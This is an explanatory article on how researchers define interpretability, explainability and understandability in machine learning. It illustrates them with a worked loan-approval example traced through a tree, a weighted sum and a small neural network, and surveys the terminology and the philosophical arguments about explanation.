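# Interpretability, explainability and understandability: what the terms mean for following a classifier's decision

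## What does it mean to trace a classifier's decision?

In machine learning, interpretability, explainability and understandability refer to a person's ability to follow how a model assigned an input to a class, or to a few closely related abilities. Researchers dispute whether the three words mean the same thing. The activity itself is clearer, since a person can work through every step of a small enough model's decision with pencil and paper.

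Classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as malignant or benign for a tumour, or approve or reject for a loan application. A classifier receives the input as a list of features, meaning recorded properties such as income, age or number of late payments. It usually learns its rule from past cases labelled with the correct class, rather than following one that someone wrote in advance. During training, a program adjusts parts of the model (the tests in a tree, the numbers in a formula) until the outputs fit those cases well. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the system as extracting relationships from data and then applying them to new instances.

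After training, a classifier is a fixed function that assigns every possible input to exactly one class. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define a model with n yes/no features as a function from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. Two features allow four inputs, but thirty allow more than a billion, far too many for a reader to follow the model from a list of inputs and outputs. The reader has to look at the model's steps instead. A trace is the sequence of steps by which a model gets from one input to its class, in a form a person could follow.

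### One applicant, three models

A lender approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. Write A = 1 for a high income and B = 1 for a guarantor, with 0 for their absence. The applicant here has A = 0 and B = 1. Suppose that the lender has three models of different types, and that all three compute this same rule. (The numbers are rounder than training would normally leave them.)

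One model is a decision tree, a chart of tests that starts at a root and ends in leaves, each leaf carrying a class. Every input picks out a single path. The loan tree tests income first:

1. Is income high? A = 0, so no. Go to the next test.
2. Is there a guarantor? B = 1, so yes. Approve.

Another is a weighted sum. Each feature has a weight, a further number called the bias goes in regardless of the input, and the lender approves if the total is positive. The formula is −1 + 2A + 2B:

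1. Income contributes 2 × 0 = 0.
2. The guarantor contributes 2 × 1 = 2.
3. With the bias, the total is −1 + 0 + 2 = 1, which is positive. Approve.

A neural network consists of small units, most of which take a weighted sum and then pass it through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give it as max(z, 0): a positive number passes through unchanged and anything else becomes 0. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, who had members of the public run networks by hand, worded it on the worksheet as "The bigger number of 0 and Updated Total". The loan network has two such units in its middle, or hidden, layer. It computes ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1), and the lender approves if the result is at least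 0.5:

1. The first hidden unit adds the features: 0 + 1 = 1. ReLU(1) = 1.
2. The second hidden unit adds them and subtracts 1: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. ReLU(0) = 0.
3. The output is 1 − 0 = 1, which is at least 0.5. Approve.

With only four possible applicants, it takes a minute to confirm that the models never disagree.

| Income high (A) | Guarantor (B) | Tree | Weighted sum | Network | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
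| 0 | 0 | no, then no | −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | no, then yes | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | approve |

### Size matters as well as type

The network needs more arithmetic than the tree, but only addition, subtraction and comparison. This goes against the common habit of classing trees and weighted sums as readable and neural networks as unreadable. Lipton (2016) rejects that habit in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, arguing that no linear model, rule system or tree is interpretable by its nature, because a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to understand than a compact network.

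Lipton also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the length of the calculation for one input, which in a tree can be far shorter. Slack and colleagues measure this length by counting the operations a program performs. In one of their trees, an input that reaches its leaf after five branchings takes 17 operations, and one that reaches its leaf after ten takes 32. By the same count, the loan tree takes 8 operations for our applicant and 5 for anyone with a high income, so some applicants' decisions are harder to trace than others.

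By contrast, the chapter *Methods Overview* in Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that a single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, and concludes that no human could follow the mapping from input to output. Each multiplication is as easy as the ones above, but there are too many of them.

The type of model still matters. Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is for a computer to answer set questions about different models, such as how few features one would have to flip to change a decision. (For our applicant the answer is one, the guarantor.) An efficient method exists for trees and for weighted sums with a threshold. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method keeps computing time from growing extremely fast as the networks get larger. They also proved that some questions are harder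 for deep networks than for shallow ones. These results are about computers, and the paper does not offer them as the right definition of interpretability. But they suggest that the folk ranking of model types has some basis for large models, even though it has none at the scale of the loan example.

### Same decisions, different traces

The tree's trace for our applicant goes through income and then the guarantor. In the weighted sum, both features enter on equal terms and the order of adding them doesn't matter. The network mixes them immediately, which makes an applicant with only a guarantor indistinguishable from one with only a high income, because both leave the hidden units at 1 and 0. Jurafsky and Martin point out this merging in a textbook network with the same hidden layer. Someone who started reading the network's trace at the hidden layer would learn that the applicant met exactly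 one condition, but not which one.

Two models of the same type can also give different traces for the same decision. A second tree could make the same predictions as the first but test for the guarantor first, approving our applicant without looking at income. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent, and illustrates them with a pair that compute "x₁ and x₂" in opposite orders. The paper also reports a search for all the small trees that were close to the best possible at predicting re-arrest, using records of 6,907 people released from prison. The search returned about 12,800 trees. Dropping the trivially redundant ones left about 3,900, and only about 2,100 of these differed in their predictions. On records of whether people would accept a shopping coupon, 666 trees came down to 55. A lender who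 deploys one tree has very likely passed over others that treat every applicant identically but give a different trace.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method for checking whether two trees are equivalent, and its running time stays manageable as the trees grow. The method compares each path in one tree with each path in the other, looking for a pair that a single input could satisfy but that end in different classes. If there is no such pair, the trees are equivalent. In both loan trees, only applicants with neither a high income nor a guarantor follow a path to rejection, and none of them could follow a path to approval in the other tree.

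The order of tests can matter in practice. If the income field on our applicant's form is blank, a clerk using the income-first tree can't get past the first test, while a clerk using the guarantor-first tree approves the loan. McTavish and colleagues add that a standard measure of feature importance gives different results for equivalent trees. A trace is therefore evidence about one model, and parts of it, such as an income test that the approval did not need, may have no bearing on which applicants get loans.

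### Terms for models and for accounts of them

An interpretable model has a form that people are meant to be able to read, such as a short tree, a rule list or a small weighted sum. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a model as "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain, and doubts that one definition could serve every domain. The loan tree and the loan sum both qualify, as do real credit scores, at least by intention. According to Lipton, the American company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum, and cites interpretability as a reason. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as an explanation that is inseparable from the computation, and notes that for most of the field's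 history only simple models with few features achieved it. Calling a model interpretable only tells us what its form is meant to do, and evidence is needed to show that readers can use it. Molnar's textbook would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse sums, "if at all".

A black box is a model whose steps a person cannot follow. According to Rudin, this happens when the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or when its owner keeps it secret. Even a simple model can therefore be a black box to some people. If the lender in the loan case refuses to disclose its two-test tree, the applicant cannot follow the decision, but the lender's staff can. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only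 age and past crimes is as accurate.

When people cannot read a model, they often turn to a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Suppose the applicant's adviser can submit trial applications to the secret tree. Removing the guarantor leads to a rejection, and raising the income changes nothing. The adviser reports that the guarantor secured the loan, without having seen any of the tree's steps. LIME, a widely known method, works similarly. It fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input and presents that sum as the explanation.

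The border between reading a model and explaining it post hoc is not sharp, as *Methods Overview* acknowledges. Its example is Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and which practitioners usually class as post hoc. For a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is just its contribution minus its average contribution across applicants. If half of all applicants have a high income and half have a guarantor, our applicant's guarantor gets 2 − 1 = +1 and the low income gets 0 − 1 = −1. It is therefore correct to say both that the low income contributed nothing to the sum and that, compared with the average applicant's income, it lowered the score.

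Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how far an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin imagines a re-arrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because those features correlate with race, an explanation that gives race as the reason could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well. Similarly, if a lender's records showed that everyone with a guarantor, and nobody else, applied in person, "approved for a high income or for applying in person" would fit every past decision, even though none of the three models has an input for how people applied.

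*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that can be tested. The variables named in an explanation must take part in the computation, and the explanation must predict in advance, within a set tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters an input. For the weighted sum, the prediction is that removing the guarantor will lower the total by 2 points, and our applicant's total does fall by 2, from 1 to −1. For the network, the explanation "a guarantor is worth 1 point" correctly predicts that our applicant's output will fall from 1 to 0. But if the applicant also has a high income, the output stays at 1 when the guarantor is removed, so the same explanation predicts the wrong result.

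That account was local because it concerned one decision. A global account covers the whole model, here "approve anyone with at least one of the two". Slack and colleagues also count small deviations from the input as local, and the textbook network mentioned earlier shows why they should. It differs from the loan network only in the number of times it subtracts the second hidden unit, which is twice. For our applicant that unit is 0, so the output is still 1 and the trace looks almost the same. If the applicant also had a high income, the output would be 2 − 2 = 0, a rejection, but nobody would suspect this from the single trace.

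Whether a local account is easier to find than a global one depends on the model, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They studied the task of finding the smallest set of features that settles a decision whatever the other features are. For our applicant, the guarantor alone is enough, while settling every applicant's case takes both features. For weighted sums, the local task is easy for a computer and the global one is intractable, while the reverse is true for trees.

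Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a model's output for a given input without running it on a computer. Lipton requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, requires that a person can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output, and it limits the depth of its trees for that reason. All three loan models meet both definitions. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) includes a looser requirement, that the user can correctly predict an interpretable model's outputs. A clerk who has learned that meeting either loan condition is enough can predict the loan network's outputs perfectly without knowing what a ReLU is. Correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone has followed the model's steps.

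We can now ask what researchers mean by interpretability, explainability and understandability, what a user needs in order to follow a decision, and whether a trace is an explanation. On the last question, Rudin argues that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations". But our applicant, given the tree's two lines, might still ask whether the low income affected the decision.

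## How do researchers use the three words?

### From comprehensibility to explainable AI

In the 1980s, researchers who built programs to learn rules from examples wanted a quality they called comprehensibility. Michalski (1983) made it a postulate in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*. A program's results should resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce after observing the same cases, and the components of those results should be "comprehensible as single 'chunks' of information, directly interpretable in natural language". The loan rule "approve anyone with a high income or a guarantor" meets the postulate, but the formula ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1), which approves the same people, does not. Michalski used "comprehensible" and "interpretable" in the same sentence without contrasting them.

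Michie, another early researcher, judged learning programs on two scales, predictive accuracy and comprehensibility. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, reports that definitions from the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy, because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. Kodratoff (1994) objected to this in *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, a lecture in Vienna, saying that the only thing industrial applications of machine learning had turned out to share was that users demanded results they could comprehend. "The problem is that we do not understand comprehensibility!", Kodratoff added, and proposed making it a research topic. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, recall that Kodratoff also called for "objective definitions", and judge that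 little had changed since.

The success of deep neural networks revived interest in the subject, now often called interpretability. Lipton argued in 2016 that the term had no agreed meaning and separated several ideas within it, including simulatability. A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, describe this definition as commonly used but object that it doesn't specify what "understandable" means. The definition also uses two of the three words to define the third.

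DARPA, the American defence research agency, chose another word, "explainable", for its Explainable AI (XAI) programme. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) searched a database of publications in December 2019 and concluded that interest in explaining AI models had spread among researchers only from 2017. The surveys that followed sorted several decades of vocabulary in different ways.

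### Synonyms, add-ons and umbrella terms

Some researchers treat the words as synonyms. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, write that comprehensibility is sometimes called interpretability or understandability. They cite two definitions, "the ability to understand the logic behind a prediction of a model" and "how well humans grasp the induced classifier". But the first concerns a single prediction and the second the whole classifier. Our applicant could follow the approval without learning what happens to people with a high income. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022) reports that papers on methods often use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably, although the words carry different weight in the technical and the social sciences.

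Others use interpretability for a property of the model and explainability for something that people add to it. Rudin uses the words this way, and Leblanc and Germain (2024) develop the distinction in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*. They call a model interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself". They use explainability for methods that bring out information that is otherwise hidden. They argue that neither can replace the other, because interpretability is a characteristic and explainability is a family of techniques, and because each gives information that the other lacks. For instance, reading a model will not show which training cases influenced it most, and an explanation of a black box can at best approximate its form.

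Leblanc and Germain acknowledge that the literature does not keep to this division. Many papers use "interpretability" for what Leblanc and Germain call explainability, including Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on Shapley values, whose title includes the phrase "interpreting model predictions". They also found two papers from 2021 that define explainability differently, one as a characteristic of a predictor and the other as a set of techniques.

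A third usage makes explainability the wider term. Markus and colleagues split it into interpretability, meaning how well a person can understand an explanation, and fidelity, their word for faithfulness. Each has two parts:

- An interpretable explanation is clear (it gives a single rationale, and a similar one for similar cases) and parsimonious (it is compact).
- A faithful explanation is complete (it gives enough information to compute the output for a given input) and sound (it is true to the model).

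"Approved because of the guarantor" is compact and true of the loan tree, but it is incomplete because nobody could use it to work out the decision for an applicant with only a high income. In this scheme, an AI system is explainable if its model is interpretable in itself or if it comes with an interpretable and faithful post hoc explanation. Every interpretable model is therefore explainable. Zhong (2026), who proposes a common framework for explanation methods in *GFGE*, also finds the opposite position in the literature, that explainable models are interpretable by default but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations.

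### Understandability at the centre

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also call explainability the broader concept, but they regard understandability as the most essential. They define a model as understandable if a person can understand what it does "without any need for explaining its internal structure", and as transparent if it is understandable by itself. They treat interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one that covers anything a model does to clarify its workings.

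The definition includes the audience because people differ in what they can understand. An explainable AI is one that, for a given audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The same tree could be explainable to the lender's staff but not to an applicant who has never seen a decision tree.

The survey's definitions are not entirely consistent. Shortly after defining understandability as a grasp of what the model does, the survey describes it as the degree to which a person can understand a decision. A person can have the first kind of understanding without the second. The clerk who knows that one condition is enough understands what the loan network does, but could not say how it reached any particular approval. The survey's list of terms also defines interpretability as the ability to explain or provide meaning in understandable terms, which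 is nearly Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and does not sound passive. Researchers who cite the survey for its definition of interpretability could therefore mean either this ability or the passive sense.

### Mechanism, meaning and domain knowledge

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) relates interpretation to what an output means for the user's purpose and explanation to the mechanism that produced it. The report's simplest example is a warning light in a car. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

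In another example, similar to the loan case, an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. An analyst explains the recommendation by putting the applicant's data into the model's equation and showing that the resulting probability falls below the threshold. An assessor interprets it by using background knowledge to conclude that the applicant is a risk because they lack a rental history, which also suggests what the applicant could do about it.

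Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory. According to this psychological theory, people store information at several levels of precision at once and prefer to base decisions on the gist, the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. An interpretable system should therefore give no more detail than the decision requires. Developers need the detailed mechanism for debugging, but it may well confuse users who know the domain but not the technology.

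Physicists have recently assigned the words almost the other way round. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. They point out that Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Explainability concerns whether the constant agrees with what physicists know from elsewhere. They hold that models that are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist, because one must understand some part of a model before connecting it with anything.

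Broniatowski therefore treats the mechanism as part of explanation, while the physicists treat it as part of interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions agree with common usage in AI. That is fair for interpretability but much less so for explainability, because few of the definitions above connect explainability with knowledge of the subject.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three aspects of interpretability. The syntactic aspect is whether a user can take in the model's content, the epistemic aspect is whether that content agrees with existing knowledge, and the pragmatic aspect is whether it serves the user's purpose. For example, a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to take in but conflicts with existing knowledge. They treat explainability as a synonym of justifiability, their name for the epistemic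 aspect, which makes it a part of interpretability. Markus and colleagues instead treat interpretability as a part of explainability.

### New definitions in 2026

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, define seven terms for software that analyses images of tissue. Interpretability means that a pathologist can understand the model's reasoning from its structure or its ordinary output, without an added explanation. Explainability means that faithful evidence accompanies the output, such as a heatmap of the regions that mattered. Because interpretability can rest on ordinary output alone, these definitions differ considerably from the division between model and add-on. A deep network that outlines cell nuclei counts as interpretable in this respect because a pathologist can inspect the outlines, even if nobody can follow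 how the network drew them.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) adapts Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' terms to software systems in general. It defines explainability as the ability to produce an explanation for a target group, in a context and with a goal. One system may explain another, and a system that explains itself is self-explainable. The paper first defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, and later adds that it must be provably correct and its contribution measurable. Few explanations in use today are likely to meet that standard. The paper also uses "post hoc" for an explanation that comes after the event, which is not the usual sense in machine learning. If a letter setting out the loan tree's path is sent the day after the decision, it is post hoc only in the paper's sense.

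In Zhong's framework, interpretability is how well an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account. For example, an analyst interprets the model and explains the result to an applicant, who must then interpret the explanation. Interpretability can therefore apply to the data, the model or the explanation, and high interpretability in one does not guarantee it in the others.

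"Interpretability" is also short for mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network compute. In the loan network, they might discover that the second hidden unit is active only for applicants who meet both conditions. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) counts this work among post hoc methods and contrasts it with interpretable models. An "interpretability researcher" may therefore work only on models that Rudin would call black boxes.

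Standards bodies also use these terms. ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification, TS 6254, with both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title. Its scope statement includes the phrase "explainability objectives of stakeholders" and lists academia, industry and policy makers as examples, so explainability is relative to an audience here too.

| Author | Year | Term | What it picks out |
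|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski | 1983 | comprehensibility | results that resemble a human expert's descriptions |
| Piltaver and colleagues | 2016 | all three words, used as synonyms | how well people grasp a classifier or the logic of a prediction |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | 2019 | comprehensibility | how few mistakes people make when they apply the model to new cases |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | 2019 | explainability | agreement with existing knowledge |
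| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | 2020 | understandability | a person's grasp of what the model does, without its internals |
| Markus and colleagues | 2020 | explainability | an interpretable model, or a black box with an interpretable and faithful explanation |
| Broniatowski | 2021 | interpretability | what an output means for the user's purpose |
| Broniatowski | 2021 | explainability | the mechanism behind an output |
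| Leblanc and Germain | 2024 | interpretability | what a person can understand from the model alone |
| Leblanc and Germain | 2024 | explainability | methods that supply further information about a model |
| Gambhir and colleagues | 2026 | interpretability | a model's inner workings |
| Gambhir and colleagues | 2026 | explainability | the link between those workings and domain knowledge |
| Innani and colleagues | 2026 | interpretability | what an expert can read from the model's structure or ordinary output |
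| Innani and colleagues | 2026 | explainability | faithful evidence alongside the output |
| Leue and colleagues | 2026 | explainability | the ability to produce explanations for a target group |
| Zhong | 2026 | interpretability | an observer's ability to derive meaning |
| Zhong | 2026 | explainability | the capacity to construct and communicate an account |

### One tree, several labels

Suppose the lender shows our applicant the loan tree's trace: income is not high, there is a guarantor, approve. Leblanc and Germain would call the tree interpretable, although nobody has applied an explanation method to it. Markus and colleagues would also call it explainable, with faithfulness guaranteed by design. For Broniatowski, the trace is an explanation but lacks an interpretation, such as "someone else will repay if you can't, so your low income is not a worry". For Leue and colleagues, the bare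 tree is not self-explainable because it cannot produce an explanation for anyone. A system that included a program for turning the tree's paths into letters could be self-explainable if the letters helped applicants to understand.

These researchers disagree not only about names but also about whether a model has to make sense as well as be readable. Replacing the tree's guarantor test with "Is the application number odd?" would leave the trace just as short and easy to follow. Under Markus and colleagues' definition, the new tree would be as explainable as the old one. Gambhir and colleagues would call it interpretable but not explainable, since nothing that lenders know about repayment connects it with application numbers. Leblanc and Germain might even find it less interpretable, because for them interpretability depends partly on whether a person thinks the decision process is justified.

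### How often papers define their terms

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how much research is based on a stated definition. They collected papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023 to 2024, although their breakdown also has a column for ICLR 2025. They searched the abstracts for "explainability", "interpretability" and the matching adjectives, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the papers that were primarily about explaining machine-learning models. They used the same model to answer 20 yes/no questions about what each of the remaining 617 papers claimed to do.

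Only 11% of the papers claimed to formally define what interpretability or explainability involves, although about 20% presented themselves as mainly theoretical. The share that reported a user study was also 11%, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% tested the faithfulness of explanations.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The survey checked the language model against its authors' own answers to 25 randomly chosen questions, and the two agreed on 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. An error rate of 12% would also be as large as the 11% being measured. The gap between papers with methods and papers with definitions is much more reliable, because it is too large for errors of that size to produce. The survey also ran the same questions on 2025 papers from two conferences in neighbouring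 fields. It found formal definitions in none of the computer-vision papers and about 4% of the language-processing papers, while user studies were more common there, at about 19% and 20%.

The survey also ran into the problem it describes. It reserves "XAI" for post hoc methods and sets interpretable models apart, but "interpretable" was one of its search terms. About half of the papers it found claimed to be primarily about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter about post hoc explanations of black boxes. The 11% therefore covers research on interpretability and explainability together, and does not show how often papers on post hoc methods define their aims.

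Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a project. They received 43 responses and based their main results on 34, leaving out nine people who had used only interpretable models. Of the 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the results reflect researchers more than companies. The respondents named 40 different methods, and the 24 who used feature attribution (scores for how much each feature contributed) used 16 of them between them. Eighteen people gave ease of use or good documentation as a reason for their choice, and ten gave rigorous testing.

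Fifteen of the 34 respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. Eight had not evaluated correctness, some because the explanations matched their expectations. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately. The paper warns that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among practitioners who misunderstood the explanations they were using.

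### When loose usage misleads

Loose usage does little harm when a paper states what it measured. Piltaver and colleagues treat three words as synonyms, but they measure how quickly and accurately people answer questions about trees, so a reader can judge the results whatever the property is called. Loose usage is also harmless in the name of a field or a search query, where the aim is to leave nothing out. The original loan tree easily satisfies most of the definitions, so which one is chosen makes little difference in that case.

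Problems arise when someone shows that a model has one of these properties and claims that it has another. For example, a supplier of pathology software could truthfully call a network interpretable in Innani and colleagues' sense because it outputs a readable map of cell nuclei. A hospital using Leblanc and Germain's definition would then believe that its staff could follow the network's reasoning. Innani and colleagues say that the distinctions matter when a regulator asks what a claim about a model means.

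Credit is similar. US rules quoted by Broniatowski require lenders who reject an applicant to give the principal reasons and accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". A message that helps applicants see what the rejection means for them would be an interpretation in Broniatowski's sense, but it could still fail the legal requirement, which concerns what went into the decision.

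A similar mistake in research on rules is to assume that a more interpretable rule is also more convincing. Many researchers assume that shorter rules are more interpretable, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found no general preference for them when 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about which rules were more plausible. In two of the four subject areas, people preferred longer rules. Short rules may still be easier to apply, but ease of application is poor evidence that people will accept a rule as a reason.

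Even the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues contains a misunderstanding of this kind. The researchers asked respondents how they had evaluated the "correctness" of their explanations, meaning faithfulness to the model. Some of the nine people who used only interpretable models replied that the model was interpretable anyway. Others mentioned user studies or comparisons with expert knowledge, and seem to have thought the question was about usefulness to experts. None of the nine had used a quantitative measure, compared with 12 of the 34. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that the nine had no need to check faithfulness, but the nine's answers do not show whether anyone could follow their models.

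## Can the three terms be given separate, exact meanings?

Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that the terms should have different meanings, regardless of common usage. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) makes the most detailed case, and argues that people often ask for explainability when what they lack is understanding.

### An argument that every network is explainable

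Their target is the common belief that accuracy trades off against explainability. According to this belief, accurate networks tend to be complex, complex networks are less explainable, and nobody can judge whether to trust a system without an explanation. Greater accuracy would then make it harder to tell whether a system deserves trust. This strikes Erasmus and colleagues as odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. Their own argument runs as follows:

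1. On four standard accounts of scientific explanation, an explanation is a certain relation between some statements and the fact they explain. Adding complexity does not break that relation.
2. All four accounts apply to the outputs of neural networks, however large.
3. Complex networks therefore remain explainable.
4. Understanding also depends on the person, and complexity can prevent it.
5. What people need is a way to turn the explanation they have into one that they understand better. This is interpretation.

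Checking each account of explanation supports the first premise. In a deductive-nomological explanation, the fact follows logically from premises that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. Adding the table's friction and the magnet's distance makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. An inductive-statistical explanation makes the fact probable instead of certain, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer. Further facts may raise or lower the probability, and a low probability makes the explanation poor, but the inference is still inductive.

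A causal-mechanical explanation cites the processes and interactions that led to an event, such as two sound waves meeting and cancelling each other out. A new-mechanist explanation describes the parts of a mechanism and what they do, as biologists do when they explain how cells build proteins. Discovering more causes or parts makes an explanation longer, but it is still causal or mechanistic.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that many bad explanations still count as explanations by this standard. If someone explains why salt dissolves and adds that a spell was cast on it, the addition makes the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation.

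For the second premise, they use the example of a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. The network is an 18-layer ResNet-18, which its developers trained on 41,479 images. In a clinic, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. A deductive explanation of one classification lists every weight, the layout of the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. The classification follows from these by arithmetic. A causal or mechanistic explanation describes the units and the signals between them. The statistical explanation cites the training procedure and the data to explain the network's accuracy, rather than the individual classification.

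### A complete printout

We can test the first premise by imagining that the hospital prints out all the weights and the activations (the units' values for one image). The loan network's printout would fit on a few lines, and anyone who can add could use it to confirm our applicant's approval.

ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights. Reading one per second, day and night, would take about four months, not counting any multiplication. But the numbers entail the output however large the network is, so the premise holds. The printout even has enough information to work out what the network would have done with a different image, since the weights fix the output for every input, though the reader lacks the time to do it. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on the subject, Beisbart and Räz (2022) report that the philosopher Humphreys calls a computation epistemically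 opaque when it has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

Erasmus and colleagues count the weights of a single network as "law-like". This is generous, because the weights describe one machine, while the law about magnets covers all ferrous metals. However, their argument does not need this claim, since the mechanistic account requires no laws and the printout describes a mechanism in full.

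Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that black boxes cannot be given explanations in the traditional sense, which have to be true, because nobody has the access to a deep network that a true explanation of a specific decision would require. One of Páez's reasons is that the selection of data, the training and the evaluation all involve randomness. But this randomness mainly affects which network the training produces. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same image every time, and every line of its printout is true. Páez also claims that examining all the weights and the structure will not enable people to understand specific decisions. The printout supports this claim, but it counts against the claim that nobody has the access a true explanation requires.

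### Does an explanation need an audience?

Pragmatic theories define explanation partly by its audience, so they would reject the first premise. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, describes a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him the latest scientific paper on chromosome 21. The paper is correct, but the boy cannot understand it, and pragmatic theorists see no point in such an explanation. On their view, the mammogram printout also explains nothing to a radiologist. Kim thinks the pragmatic view suits AI especially well because the demand for explainable AI comes largely from what users can legitimately expect.

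Kim also sees the danger in judging explanations by their effect on an audience, since a misleading story might be the best way to make doctors trust a system. Kim therefore proposes a test with three conditions: the listener can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, the account is reasonably accurate, and the listener's answers are not lucky guesses. Our applicant might have to say what would have happened without the guarantor, and then answer a few variations of that question.

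Páez rejects pragmatic theories of explanation because they lack objectivity, but also wants research to aim at understanding. Páez argues that an aid to understanding, unlike an explanation, need not be true in every detail. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but it works because it gets the lines, stations and intersections right. Similarly, a simplified model of a neural network can help people understand the network, as long as they know where the simplification is inaccurate.

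Erasmus and colleagues answer the pragmatic objection by pointing out that there are several traditional accounts of explanation, so people can choose whichever suits their purpose without writing the audience into the definition. They add that pragmatists accept the basic structure of an explanation and only add to it, so a pragmatist could adapt Erasmus and colleagues' theory of interpretation with some additions.

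They rely most on the third reply. Recent philosophers of understanding mostly agree that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting some further condition that depends on the person. So there can be an explanation without understanding. People can explain things they don't yet understand, and doing so is part of learning.

This last reply is logically sound, but it doesn't refute Kim. Kim adopts the pragmatic view because of what explanations are for, rather than inferring it from the claim that understanding requires an explanation. Both sides agree that the printout is accurate, complete and useless to a radiologist, but they disagree about whether to call it an explanation.

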